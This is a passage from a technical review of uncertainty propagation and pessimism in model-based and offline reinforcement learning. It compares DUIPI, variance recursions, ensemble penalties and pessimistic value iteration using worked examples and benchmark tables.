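| DUIPI (weights P²) | 0.462 | 0.02 | 52 |
| Weights P | 0.887 | 0.55 | 10 |

The P-weighted result is nearly exact because the two possible next states share almost the same error. An operator using it would take the certain 40, as would one using the correct calculation.

### A smaller local term

The $Q_{\max}^2$ in the local term can make the bound useless. For the earlier action with 20 recorded uses and a Q-value of 6.75, the correct standard deviation is 1.21 if the errors in the two later values are independent, and 1.44 if they are perfectly correlated. The uncertainty Bellman equation gives 2.58 with $Q_{\max}=10$, the smallest value the example allows. But $Q_{\max}$ has to bound the Q-values of every state in every possible model, and if it is 50, the equation gives a standard deviation of 11.5, which is larger than the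 Q-value.

Zhou and colleagues replace $Q_{\max}$ by the mean values of the next states. Their local term is

$$w(s,a)=\mathrm{Var}\Big(R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bar V(s')\Big)$$

It keeps the negative covariances between the transition probabilities, so adding a constant to all values leaves it unchanged. When state-action pairs are independent, it is the entry of the matrix *B* in the full-matrix method's closed form. In the example, it gives a total standard deviation of 1.49, just above the 1.44 for perfectly correlated errors. Zhou and colleagues prove that their bound is never looser than the original under the same assumptions.

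### The gap and the exact variance

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, worked out how much this tighter bound still overstates the variance. They cite the method of Schneegass and colleagues as earlier work but say that it assumes normally distributed values. The first-order rule doesn't need that assumption, which matters only for turning ξ into a probability.

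For known rewards and a given policy, write *w* for the variance of the expected next value when each next state has its mean value. The exact posterior variance *U* then satisfies

$$U(s)=\gamma^2\Big(w(s)-g(s)+\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim\bar P}\big[U(s')\big]\Big)$$

$$g(s)=\mathbb E_P\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a,s'\sim\pi,P}\big(V^P(s')-\bar V(s')\big)\Big]$$

The difference in the last bracket is the error in a next state's value if *P* is the true model. The gap *g* measures how much these errors vary across next states. When the errors differ, they partly cancel in the average, and subtracting *g* accounts for this. Luis and colleagues write that the gap is zero only if there is no model uncertainty or if both the system and the policy are deterministic. Their formula also gives zero whenever all next states have the same error, as B and C do.

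Their example has a start state that leads with probability 0.7 or 0.6 to a state worth 50 or 40, and otherwise to a state worth 0. The four combinations are equally likely, so the start state is worth 35, 30, 28 or 24. The variance of these four values is 15.7, which the exact recursion reproduces. The bound of Zhou and colleagues is 21.3, or 36% too high. The local term *w* − *g* is −0.6 here. A negative value looks odd for an uncertainty, but it is needed to get the right total. DUIPI's formulas come close, at 15.6, because only one of the two next states has an uncertain value, so there is no covariance to omit.

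The gap depends on how values vary from model to model, so estimating it requires sampling models. With *N* sampled models, the exact recursion requires solving *N* + 2 Bellman equations, compared with *N* + 1 for taking the variance of the sampled values directly and two for the bound with mean values. The exact recursion therefore saves no computation over direct sampling for the same *N*, but according to Luis and colleagues it needs fewer models. In their exploration tests, it performed at least as well as the direct variance at every ensemble size, and the direct variance needed larger ensembles to match it.

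### Where loops break the bound

All these results assume that the controller never returns to a state, and most control tasks violate that assumption. The inequality for the next states' values still holds in a loop, but adding the local term is no longer justified, because doing so treats an action's own errors as independent of the values that follow.

In the earlier system with one state and one action, where γ is 0.9, the correct standard deviation is 10. There is only one possible next state, so P and P² are both 1 and the gap is zero. The original recursion, its tighter version and the exact one all give

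$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-0.9^2}}=2.3$$

which is also DUIPI's figure. The "upper bound" and the "exact variance" are both too small by a factor of more than four.

Most loops are milder, and repeating the rough RiverSwim calculation shows how much the P weights help there. As before, the policy always swims right, γ is 0.95, and only the expected reward at the right end is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1.

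| Calculation | Left end of the river | Right end |
|---|---|---|
| All covariances | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Weights P | 0.74 | 1.8 |
| DUIPI | 0.006 | 1.1 |

The P-weighted figures are about three times too small at both ends. Tripling ξ would nearly correct them, but no single ξ would do the same for DUIPI's figures.

The standard way to handle loops is to give each state a separate copy for every time step of the episode, so that the controller never visits the same copy twice. O'Donoghue and colleagues and Luis and colleagues both regard the no-loop assumption as harmless for this reason. But the proof also requires the copies' errors to be independent, which means estimating each copy only from data recorded at its time step. In a 40-step episode, this divides the data among up to 40 copies. If the copies share one estimate, they also share its error, and the recursion understates the uncertainty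 just as before. A plant that runs continuously also has no natural way to number its steps.

Zhou and colleagues defend the independence assumption by pointing out that many algorithms draw a new model at every step of a simulated run. Those simulations match the assumption, but the real system's transition probabilities stay the same between visits, so any error in estimating them repeats on every visit.

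A Dirichlet prior gives every transition some probability, so the sampled models contain loops even if the real system has none. Luis and colleagues report that the exact recursion can then produce negative variances. They set negative local terms to zero, which gives a result between that of the exact recursion and the bound of Zhou and colleagues.

They tested the clipped version on a maze with loops, which has seven rooms and 181 states, and let the controller explore for 5,000 episodes of 40 steps. It lost less reward than the other methods, including the direct sample variance. They attribute the direct variance's poor result to its larger estimates, which kept the controller exploring for longer. In a maze with loops, a correct variance should be larger than the recursion's, because the recursion drops covariances that sampling whole models keeps. The test therefore supports using the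 recursion to guide exploration, but it doesn't show that the recursion's variances are more accurate. For a cautious policy, an estimate that is too small is harmful because it removes protection.

### Learning the variance with a neural network

When states are continuous measurements such as joint angles, and so too numerous to list in a table, a neural network can learn the solution of a variance recursion the same way networks learn Q-values. For each recorded transition, the target is the local term plus γ² times the network's current estimate for the next state and action. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's estimate for the current state and action closer to this target.

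O'Donoghue and colleagues did this for exploration in 57 Atari video games. They added a variance output to DQN, a standard algorithm for such games, which slowed it by about 10%. The median score rose from 79% of a human expert's to 95%, and to 126% when they passed the variance back over 150 steps at a time. With a bonus for local uncertainty alone, the median was 77%. They call the method a heuristic because the games contain loops, the policy keeps changing and the local term is only approximate.

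The method of Zhou and colleagues already uses the recursion for caution, while still collecting new data. Several networks each predict the next state and reward, and another network assigns a value to each prediction. The variance of these values is the local term, and adding the local terms backwards along a simulated run gives the variance of each Q-value. The method uses the standard deviation to penalise changes in the policy's action probabilities, so the policy stays closer to the previous one where the Q-values are uncertain.

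*Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to offline data. Its algorithm, QU-SAC, trains five models of the system on the data. Each model generates simulated runs, and a separate critic network for each model learns Q-values from them. The policy maximises the critics' average Q-value minus one standard deviation.

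The offline version doesn't use the exact recursion. Even the tighter local term of Zhou and colleagues was tiny, around 0.001 in many tasks, and a network had trouble learning from it. Luis and colleagues replaced that term with the variance of the five critics' Q-values. This is already an estimate of the whole variance, so passing it through the recursion counts the same uncertainty many times.

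They tested this on D4RL, a public benchmark for offline learning, using four data sets of different quality for each of three simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. The scores below are averages over all twelve data sets, with five training runs on each. In the right-hand column, each model has two critics and the algorithm uses the lower of their values, a common safeguard against overestimation.

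| Source of caution | One critic per model | Two critics per model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the critics | 48.8 | 70.7 |
| Variance of the critics | 55.8 | 72.7 |
| Variance passed through the recursion | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| MOPO (penalty for uncertainty about the next state) | 52.1 | 66.8 |

With one critic per model, the recursion scores almost 15 points higher than the plain variance. About 85% of that gain comes from one robot, the one-legged Hopper. With two critics the advantage disappears, and taking the lower of their two values without a variance penalty does just as well. Luis and colleagues suspect the penalty was too strong in this case, since they used the same multiple throughout. The best method they list for comparison, CBOP, scored 79.3.

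The fixed multiple also makes the left-hand column hard to interpret. If the critics' variance were the same everywhere, the recursion would multiply it by γ²/(1 − γ²). For γ = 0.99, a common choice, this factor is 49, so the standard deviation would be seven times as large. The plain variance might have done better with a multiple of seven instead of one. The experiment shows that a stronger penalty helped on Hopper, but it doesn't show that the improvement came from carrying the variance through the Bellman equation.

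### DUIPI's approximation inside a network

Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024) use a diagonal approximation much like DUIPI's in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A learned model predicts a mean and a variance for the next state, and their algorithm, MOMBO, passes both through the layers of the Q-network. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and its variance is the sum of the input variances, each multiplied by its squared weight. The next step sets negative results to zero, and exact formulas give the new mean and variance. The algorithm drops all covariances because keeping them would take time quadratic in the number of units and, in the researchers' view, wouldn't improve results enough to justify it.

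Units in the same layer share their inputs, so their errors are rarely independent. If two units carry the same error and the next layer averages them, MOMBO's standard deviation is too small by a factor of √2. If the next layer subtracts one from the other, the errors cancel, but MOMBO's standard deviation is still positive. Because network weights can have either sign, MOMBO can underestimate or overestimate the uncertainty, whereas DUIPI's error in the variance passed on from later states has only one direction.

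Akgül and colleagues compare MOMBO with methods that estimate the variance from random samples of the next state, such as the algorithm MOBILE, which uses ten. MOMBO needs only two passes through the network, and its training converged faster, with similar final performance. They also present it as an advantage that MOMBO's variance was much smaller than the spread of 10,000 samples in a small example. But the spread of Q-values over possible next states doesn't shrink with more samples, so MOMBO's smaller variance may be an underestimate.

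### Ensembles and independent targets

Many offline methods measure uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble instead of solving a variance recursion. The ensemble consists of several networks that learn Q-values from the same data but start from different random weights. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that the way the networks compute their targets matters a great deal. With independent targets, each network uses its own estimate of the next state's value, and the policy subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's spread only when it compares actions. With shared targets, all the networks learn from one cautious target, such as the mean of their estimates minus the standard deviation.

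Their analysis uses infinitely wide networks, for which training has an exact solution. Let *e* be the part of a network's estimate that still depends on its random starting weights after it has fitted the data. Let *C* be the matrix that describes how the estimate for each next state and action depends on the recorded ones, and let $G=1+\gamma C+\gamma^2C^2+\dots$ carry errors through all later steps. Apart from terms that vanish with training, the penalties are

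$$\text{independent: }\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(Ge)^2\big]}\qquad\qquad\text{shared: }G\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[e^2\big]}$$

where squares and roots apply to each entry separately. Independent targets carry the errors forward with their signs and take the standard deviation at the end, as the full-matrix method does, so shared errors and loops cause no special difficulty. Shared targets take the standard deviation first and then carry it forward. If *G* has negative entries, the result can be negative, and the penalty becomes a bonus for uncertainty.

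Ghasemipour and colleagues tested how easily this happens, using simple linear models and randomly generated data. In 221 of 1,000 simulations, shared targets gave a bonus to at least one state-action pair. When values are stored in a table, each estimate is an average of recorded outcomes, so *C* has no negative entries and a bonus is impossible. The flaw arises when networks generalise from one state to another.

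They compared the two designs, independent and shared targets, on the D4RL benchmark. The designs differ by two lines of code. In the hardest tasks, called antmaze, a four-legged robot must cross a maze, with a reward only at the goal and data from runs along arbitrary paths. Their algorithm MSG, with 64 networks and independent targets, scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two largest mazes, while IQL, the best earlier method they list, scored 39.6 and 47.5. Shared targets failed completely on antmaze with either 4 or 64 networks. On the easier walking tasks, 4 networks that shared their lowest estimate as a target did as well as MSG, but with 64 networks their results fell sharply on seven of twelve data sets.

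These results depend on the ensemble and on two settings that Ghasemipour and colleagues chose separately for each task. MSG subtracted four or eight standard deviations, and on most mazes it also used an extra term that lowers the values of actions unlike the recorded ones.

Later work accepted the finding but explained it differently. *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023) uses independent targets for antmaze and shared ones for the walking tasks, because it considers shared targets too pessimistic in the mazes. Ghasemipour and colleagues had warned that shared targets can be too optimistic. Both are possible under the two formulas. When *G* has no negative entries, the shared penalty is always at least as large as the independent one, because errors can no longer cancel, and the difference adds up over a long route. When *G* has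 negative entries, the shared penalty can drop below zero. We can't tell from the failure on antmaze alone which happened there.

### Limits of ensemble disagreement

Even with independent targets, the disagreement measures only the part of the model uncertainty that comes from missing data. In the formula, *e* is zero for any next state and action that the data contain, because every network fits the same records there. If three hard runs of the pump all went well, every network learns that hard running is safe, and they agree on the value of 20, even if the three successes were luck. Training each network on a random resample of the records wouldn't help, because every resample would also contain only successes. To correct for luck, the ensemble needs something like the Dirichlet prior.

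*Bayesian Bellman Operators* (2021) objects more generally to methods that treat targets as samples of the value. A target contains the network's current estimate of the next value, so it is a noisy sample of one Bellman update, not a sample from the distribution of possible values. These methods therefore misinterpret the spread of the targets.

Ensembles also require a lot of compute. If the networks' estimates were independent and normally distributed, the spread of 4 networks would miss the true standard deviation by about 40% on average, and that of 64 by about 9%. But MSG with 64 separate networks trains at about a ninth of the speed of a single one. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three designs that reduce the compute by having ensemble members share most of their weights. All were unreliable on antmaze and failed under most settings. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework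 for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents another weight-sharing design, which uses the members' disagreement as a penalty while learning the Q-values.

There is still no agreement on where the penalty belongs. *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses independent targets and takes a lower bound at the end. *UNIQ* (2026) puts the mean minus a multiple of the spread back into the Bellman target, so the penalty recurs at every step. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the values of all actions in a state as one joint vector and guards against a set of plausible vectors. This preserves the correlations between the actions' errors, which DUIPI discards when a policy mixes actions.

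Other recent methods use a distribution over models without computing the standard deviation of the value. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) evaluates a policy by its average value over an ensemble of models, which is never lower than its value in the worst of them. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) also averages over models but gives more weight to those in which the action has a low value.

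*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) draws a model for each Bellman update and proves that, for a fixed distribution over models, the average update converges to the policy's value in the averaged model. Redrawing the model at every update thus removes the lasting differences between models that a propagated standard deviation is meant to measure. Any caution then has to come from how the algorithm chooses the distribution.

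## Subtracting the penalty inside every update

The methods so far compute the uncertainty of a value in a recursion of its own. An alternative is to subtract a penalty $\Gamma(s,a)$ from the value itself at every Bellman update:

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q_k(s',a')-\Gamma(s,a)$$

The penalty is a multiple of the standard deviation of the error that one action's estimated probabilities and rewards cause in a single update. The next pass starts from the reduced values, so penalties in later states carry back to earlier states as rewards do.

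The result is the policy's Q-function in a model whose rewards are lower by Γ, whereas Schneegass and colleagues had required the Q-function in the estimated model itself. To recover the expected reward, one has to evaluate the finished policy again without the penalties.

In return, the policy stops oscillating. If Γ is fixed, the update is ordinary value iteration with different rewards, so it converges and has an optimal deterministic policy. In the machine example, selling is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and keeping the machine for one more step is worth 0.9 − 0.5 + 0.9 · 8 = 7.6, so the policy sells and does not switch. Keeping the machine forever is worth 4.0, compared with 7.85 under DUIPI. 4.0 is the correct lower value because the error in the reward recurs at every step. However, diversification does not reduce the penalty, so a mixture of two equally good actions gets the same penalty as either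 action alone.

### DUIPI-QM

Hans and Udluft tried a version of this in 2010 called DUIPI-QM, for "Q-modification". Each pass computes Q and σQ with DUIPI's formulas, replaces Q with Q − ξσQ, and uses the modified values for both the policy and the next pass. They designed it for exploration, with negative ξ, so it adds a bonus instead of subtracting a penalty.

DUIPI-QM does not use a local penalty. σQ already includes the uncertainty inherited from later states, and the algorithm counts that part again at every step. In the system with one state and one action, where γ is 0.9 and the reward has a standard deviation of 1, the four calculations subtract these totals at ξ = 1:

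| Calculation | Total subtracted |
|---|---|
| Full-matrix method | 10 |
| DUIPI | 2.3 |
| Local penalty in every update | 10 |
| DUIPI-QM | 22.9 |

DUIPI-QM therefore needs a much smaller ξ than DUIPI. With ξ = −0.049, it earned 3.16 million on RiverSwim, the highest average in the comparison, and 565 on Trap. Hans and Udluft explain that the missing covariances matter less because the Q-values themselves propagate the uncertainty along the river.

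The earlier rough calculation for RiverSwim, where the reward at the right end has a standard deviation of *b*, supports this. DUIPI-QM gives the left end a bonus of 0.23*b*, about twenty times DUIPI's, although its ξ is forty times smaller. The bonus outweighs the small reward once *b* exceeds about 430, compared with 8,400 for DUIPI.

The drawback is that the values can diverge. A bonus raises the values, larger values raise DUIPI's transition variance, and a larger variance raises the next bonus. Hans and Udluft write that Q and σQ stay finite if ξ + γ < 1. Every negative ξ satisfies this condition as written, including those that make Q and σQ diverge. Their experiments used ξ = −0.049 with γ = 0.95, which suggests that they meant |ξ| + γ < 1.

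With the absolute value, the condition |ξ| + γ < 1 is sufficient. If no value or standard deviation exceeds *M* in size, DUIPI's formulas keep the next standard deviation within γ*M* plus a constant, and the next value within γ(1 + |ξ|)*M* plus a constant. The factor γ(1 + |ξ|) is below 1 whenever |ξ| + γ is. In the experiments, the reward for the other uncertainty propagation methods first rose and then fell as |ξ| grew, but DUIPI-QM reached its limit on |ξ| before any fall appeared.

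Hans and Udluft left the cautious use of DUIPI-QM, with positive ξ, to future work. A small calculation suggests that its results would depend on the sign of the rewards. Suppose all states are alike, each action has been observed 20 times and led to each of two states 10 times, γ is 0.95 and ξ is 1. If every step gives a known reward of 1, the true value is 20 but DUIPI-QM converges to 3.0. If the known reward is −1, the true value is −20 but DUIPI-QM's values fall without limit, and they would do so with up to about 330 observations per action. Because all outcomes are equally good, the error comes entirely from DUIPI's overstated transition term.

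### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, use a local penalty and limit the values to a possible range. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, applies to tasks with a fixed number of steps *H*, rewards between 0 and 1, and no discounting. It sets the value after the last step to zero and works backwards. At each step *h* it does the following for every state and action:

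1. Estimate the Bellman update of the next step's values from the data.
2. Subtract the penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$.
3. Raise negative results to 0 and cut results above *H* − *h* + 1 down to that number, the most that the remaining steps can pay.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result and record that result as the state's value $\hat V_h(s)$.

The penalty is the kind of bonus that exploration methods such as MBIE-EB add, with its sign reversed. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out the drawback that the policy avoids regions with little data even if they are good.

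The theory makes one demand on the penalty. Let $\mathbb B_h$ be the Bellman update with the true probabilities and rewards, and $\hat{\mathbb B}_h$ its estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the penalty has to cover the one-step error everywhere at once:

$$\big|(\hat{\mathbb B}_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)-(\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)\big|\le\Gamma_h(s,a)\quad\text{for all }s,a,h$$

Jin and colleagues write ξ for this failure probability, which has nothing to do with the caution parameter.

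If the inequality holds, the computed values are lower bounds on the chosen policy's true values. The proof works backwards from the end of the last step, where the computed and true values are both zero. Suppose the computed values are lower bounds at step *h* + 1. At step *h*, the estimated update minus the penalty is at most the true update of those computed values. The true update averages with non-negative weights, so replacing the computed values with the policy's true values, which are at least as high, cannot lower the result. The result is then the policy's true Q-value at step *h*. Raising negative numbers to zero keeps the bound valid because true values are never negative. The computed values are therefore lower bounds at step *h* too, and by induction at every earlier step. Because the inequality covers all pairs together, the bound holds in every state at once, with the same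 probability 1 − δ.

Jin and colleagues use this argument to compare the computed values with those of the best policy. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) prove the bound for the chosen policy's own values in tasks that never end. These tasks have no last step to start from, so they use *g*, the smallest value of the true Q-value minus the computed Q-value. One Bellman update shows that a negative *g* would have to satisfy *g* ≥ γ*g*, which no negative number does, so *g* is at least zero.

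A lower bound alone would be worth little, since zero is also one. Jin and colleagues show that the policy's loss compared with the best policy π* is limited too:

$$V^{*}(s)-V^{\hat\pi}(s)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\mid s_1=s\big]$$

The factor 2 arises because an estimate can already be too low by Γ before the algorithm subtracts another Γ. The expectation covers only the states and actions that the best policy visits, so penalties elsewhere do not count. A bad action that was lucky on its only trial cannot add to the bound, so the overestimation term in Buckman and colleagues' inequality disappears. The operators' frequent mistakes do not add to the bound either, so the new policy can do much better than theirs if the data also contain the right actions. If the right actions are missing, the penalties on them are large and the bound is useless. Jin and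 colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this part of the loss, up to factors that depend on the size of the problem. Their proof covers systems whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in *d* known features, a class that includes finite tables.

The hard part is proving that a given penalty meets the requirement, because the algorithm computes $\hat V_{h+1}$ from the same data that it uses to estimate the update. Choosing a penalty large enough for every value function the algorithm might produce makes the penalty proportional to *dH* in the linear case. Using a separate part of the data for each step reduces the penalty to order √*d* · *H*, but leaves each step with only 1/*H* of the data. For finite tables, Chen and colleagues avoid both problems with a "leave-one-out" argument, which handles the dependence in the proof and lets the algorithm use all the data on every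 pass.

### Penalties based on the variance

The simplest penalty for a table comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the largest possible value $V_{\max}$ and the count. A penalty based on Bernstein's inequality also uses the estimated variance of the next state's value. Without constants and logarithms, they are

$$\Gamma_{\text{Hoeffding}}=\frac{V_{\max}}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}},\qquad \Gamma_{\text{Bernstein}}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(V)}{N(s,a)}}+\frac{V_{\max}}{N(s,a)}$$

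The square root is essentially the local transition uncertainty that the full-matrix method starts from, including the negative covariances between probabilities. The last term covers cases in which the estimated variance is zero by luck. The pump is such a case, with 200 gentle steps and three hard ones on record and no breakdowns. With $V_{\max}=20$ and all constants set to 1, the penalties per step are:

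| Action | Observations | Hoeffding | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 200 | 1.41 | 0.10 |
| Hard | 3 | 11.5 | 6.7 |

The Hoeffding penalty exceeds the reward of either action, so both have a value of zero and the policy can't rank them. With the Bernstein penalty, gentle running has a value of 9.0, close to the true 10, and hard running has a value of 3.4, so the policy runs the pump gently without needing a prior.

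The updates may fail to converge because the Bernstein penalty depends on the values. Suppose an action led to a better state once in 100 trials and otherwise to states worth 0. If the better state's value rises by 1, the action's expected value rises by 0.009 at γ = 0.9, but a penalty of two standard errors rises by 0.02, so the action's penalized value falls. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) notes that an update combining the two terms need not contract, meaning the remaining error need not shrink on every pass.

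The remedy is to use the larger of the two terms instead of their sum. In the example, the larger term is $V_{\max}/N$, so the penalty stays constant and the action keeps its gain of 0.009. With Chen and colleagues' constants, the variance term is larger only when the variance is high enough to keep that term's slope below half the next state's probability. If γ is at least ½, a better next state therefore never makes an action look worse, and each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ.

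Chen and colleagues also give the sharpest known result on how much data this requires, which *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) first established. With known rewards between 0 and 1 and independently drawn transitions, the policy comes within ε of the best one if the total number of transitions is of the order

$$\frac{|S|\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

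The coefficient *C*\* is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair occurs in the data. In the worst case, no algorithm can succeed with fewer transitions, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The result holds at every level of accuracy, whereas earlier ones applied only when the dataset exceeded some large minimum size.

The cube comes from the variance term. Let *H* now stand for 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. A Hoeffding penalty is proportional to *H*, the largest possible value, and the best policy incurs about *H* of them. With *n* observations per pair, the total is $H^2/\sqrt n$, so *n* has to grow with *H*⁴ to keep the total constant. The variance of the next value can reach *H*² at a single step but not at every step, because the variances along the path sum to the variance of the whole return, which is at most about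 *H*². The average step therefore has a variance of about *H* and a Bernstein penalty of about $\sqrt{H/n}$, so *n* only has to grow with *H*³. At γ = 0.96, where *H* is 25, the Bernstein penalty cuts the required data by a factor of about 25.

These formulas describe growth rates, so an engineer can't use them to decide how much data to collect. For ten states, γ = 0.9, *C*\* = 2 and an error of a tenth of the largest value, the expression gives 20,000 transitions, but the constants in Chen and colleagues' proof would multiply that by more than 19,000.

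*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews bounds that adapt to each problem. The main term in these bounds multiplies the mismatch between the data and the best policy by the standard deviation of the reward plus the next value. On a path without randomness, this term is zero, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

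Pessimistic Q-learning subtracts penalties without building a model, which saves memory but requires more data. Chen and colleagues report that the amount of data needed grows with the fifth power of *H* for Hoeffding penalties, and with the fourth power for Bernstein penalties at high accuracy. More elaborate versions reduce this to the third power, but only once the data set is very large. It is still unknown whether any method without a model can match the best rate at all levels of accuracy.

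### Adding standard deviations or adding variances

A local penalty passes standard deviations back through the Bellman update, whereas DUIPI passes back variances. Suppose a path has 25 steps and each contributes an error with standard deviation σ. Adding the standard deviations gives 25σ. Adding the variances gives 25σ², and so a standard deviation of 5σ. The correct figure depends on the correlation between the errors:

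| Correlation between any two errors | Correct standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5σ |
| 0.1 | 9.2σ |
| 0.5 | 18σ |
| 1 | 25σ |

The standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard deviations, however the errors are correlated, so 25σ is always safe. 5σ is correct only if the errors are uncorrelated, and with a correlation of just 0.1 it is too small by almost half. The gap widens with the horizon. For a process that runs forever with γ = 0.99, the totals are 100σ and 7.1σ.

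The same holds for branching paths and loops. In the full-matrix method's closed form, one-step errors contribute to a Q-value with nonnegative weights. To first order, adding up their standard deviations with the same weights therefore cannot understate the uncertainty of a fixed policy. The variance recursions of O'Donoghue and colleagues can understate it in loops.

With only one source of error, subtracting the penalty inside every update doesn't overstate anything either. In the example of the operator who can take a guaranteed 40 or head for a distant state worth an uncertain 100, the penalty of 80 reduces that state's value to 20. Ordinary updates carry 54% of that back through the five intermediate states, which gives the correct lower value of 11.

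Subtracting the penalty inside every update penalizes too much when the uncertainty comes from many independent sources. Suppose a route passes through 25 states, each with an estimated reward of 1 and an independent standard deviation of 0.3, and the alternative is a guaranteed 20. Ignoring discounting, the route is worth 25 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so at ξ = 1 its lower value is 23.5 and a cautious policy should take it. Local penalties add up to 7.5 and reduce the route's value to 17.5, so the policy takes the 20. If all 25 rewards came from one badly calibrated sensor, 17.5 would be correct, and DUIPI's 23.5 would make the controller choose the wrong route.

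## What the lower value guarantees

A user who sees a lower value of 23.5 will want to know how likely the true value is to fall below it. Schneegass and colleagues answer with a probability that depends on ξ. If the errors in the Q-values follow a normal distribution, the claim is

$$\Pr\big(Q^{\pi}_{\text{true}}(s,a)>Q(s,a)-\xi\,\sigma Q(s,a)\big)=F(\xi)$$

where *F* is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probability is 84.1% at ξ = 1 and 97.7% at ξ = 2, and 99% requires a ξ of about 2.33. Hans and Udluft give the equation in this form. Scholl and colleagues print 1 − *F*(ξ) on the right-hand side, which is a slip. At ξ = 2 it would make the probability 2.3%, and more caution would make the guarantee weaker. The algorithm itself never uses the probability, so the slip doesn't change its policies.

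A frequentist takes the probability in the equation over the data sets that might have been recorded, with the true model fixed. A Bayesian takes it over the models that are still plausible given the recorded data. The difference matters once the same data also determine the policy.

### Input variances and the prior

The propagated standard deviation is right only if the variances of the estimated probabilities and rewards are right. With little data, these variances depend heavily on the prior. After three hard runs of the pump without a breakdown, the lower value of running hard forever at ξ = 1 is 6.3 with a Dirichlet parameter of α = 0.1, 3.5 with α = 0.625, and 3.4 with α = 1. The true value is 3.6, so the prior with α = 0.1 gives a false lower bound. After 300 hard runs with 150 breakdowns, all three priors give 3.5.

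Schneegass and colleagues accept this dependence and write that the prior has to represent the user's belief. A user without a firm belief can repeat the calculation with several priors and see whether the policy changes. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, recommend hierarchical models, which estimate from the data how similar the states are and use the data from well-recorded states to help estimate the others. DUIPI would discard the resulting covariances between states.

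No prior over transition probabilities accounts for a state that leaves out something important. If the pump wears out and the record doesn't include its age, more data make the estimates more precise but don't correct them. Mannor and colleagues warn that their formulas assume data from a Markov process. In their 2007 test on the catalogue firm's customers, they ensured this by sampling single transitions instead of whole customer histories, so the good results are little evidence that the formulas work on data that violate the assumption.

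### Values are not linear in the probabilities

The first-order rule assumes that an error in a probability changes the value in proportion. It also takes the value in the estimated model as the centre of the distribution. Mannor and colleagues calculated how far that centre is off for a fixed policy. Let *P* be the transition matrix under the policy, *V* its vector of true values, and $X=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$ the matrix of expected discounted visits. To second order, the average error of the estimated values is

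$$\mathbb E[\hat V]-V\;\approx\;\gamma^2XKV+\gamma Xb,\qquad K_{ij}=\sum_k\mathrm{Cov}(\hat P_{ij},\hat P_{ik})\,X_{ki}$$

The vector *b* is a similar term for rewards that depend on the next state. It is zero if every outcome of an action gives the same reward. The factor $X_{ki}$ counts the visits to state *i* after a move from *i* to *k*, so the bias comes entirely from returning to a state. A policy that never revisits a state has no bias, because each estimated probability enters the value only once.

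For the pump under constant hard running, with a true survival rate of 0.5 and *n* recorded hard runs, the formula reduces to

$$\gamma^2\,\frac{V}{(1-\gamma p)^2}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{n}=\frac{2.43}{n}$$

The exact bias in the last column comes from averaging the estimated value over all possible records.

| Hard runs | Standard deviation | Bias by the formula | Exact bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.72 | 0.81 | 2.06 |
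| 30 | 0.54 | 0.081 | 0.087 |
| 300 | 0.17 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

With ten times the data, the formula's bias falls to a tenth but the standard deviation only to about a third. Mannor and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the counts of all state-action pairs grow together. The bias therefore matters mainly for small samples and long horizons. When the catalogue data was split into parts of about 1.6 million observations, the average size of the bias was 0.42% of the value at a discount factor of 0.98 and 2.38% at 0.996, where it was almost half as large as the spread. With parts of 657,000 observations, 95.5% of estimates were within two standard deviations of the true value at a discount factor of 0.98, and 92.2% were at 0.996.

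Subtracting the estimated bias before subtracting ξσ would not correct for the effect of nonlinearity on the standard deviation, which can be larger than the bias. When a record makes the pump look too reliable, it also makes the value more sensitive to the survival rate, so the calculated standard deviation grows and protects against the overestimate. The opposite happens when each step has a cost of 2 instead of a reward of 2, as for a fault that persists with probability 0.5. A record that makes the fault look too short-lived also makes the standard deviation too small. The table shows how often the true value exceeds the lower value at ξ = 2 when the estimates are relative frequencies. The nominal figure is 97.7%.

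| Observations | Reward of 2 per step | Cost of 2 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 95.1% |
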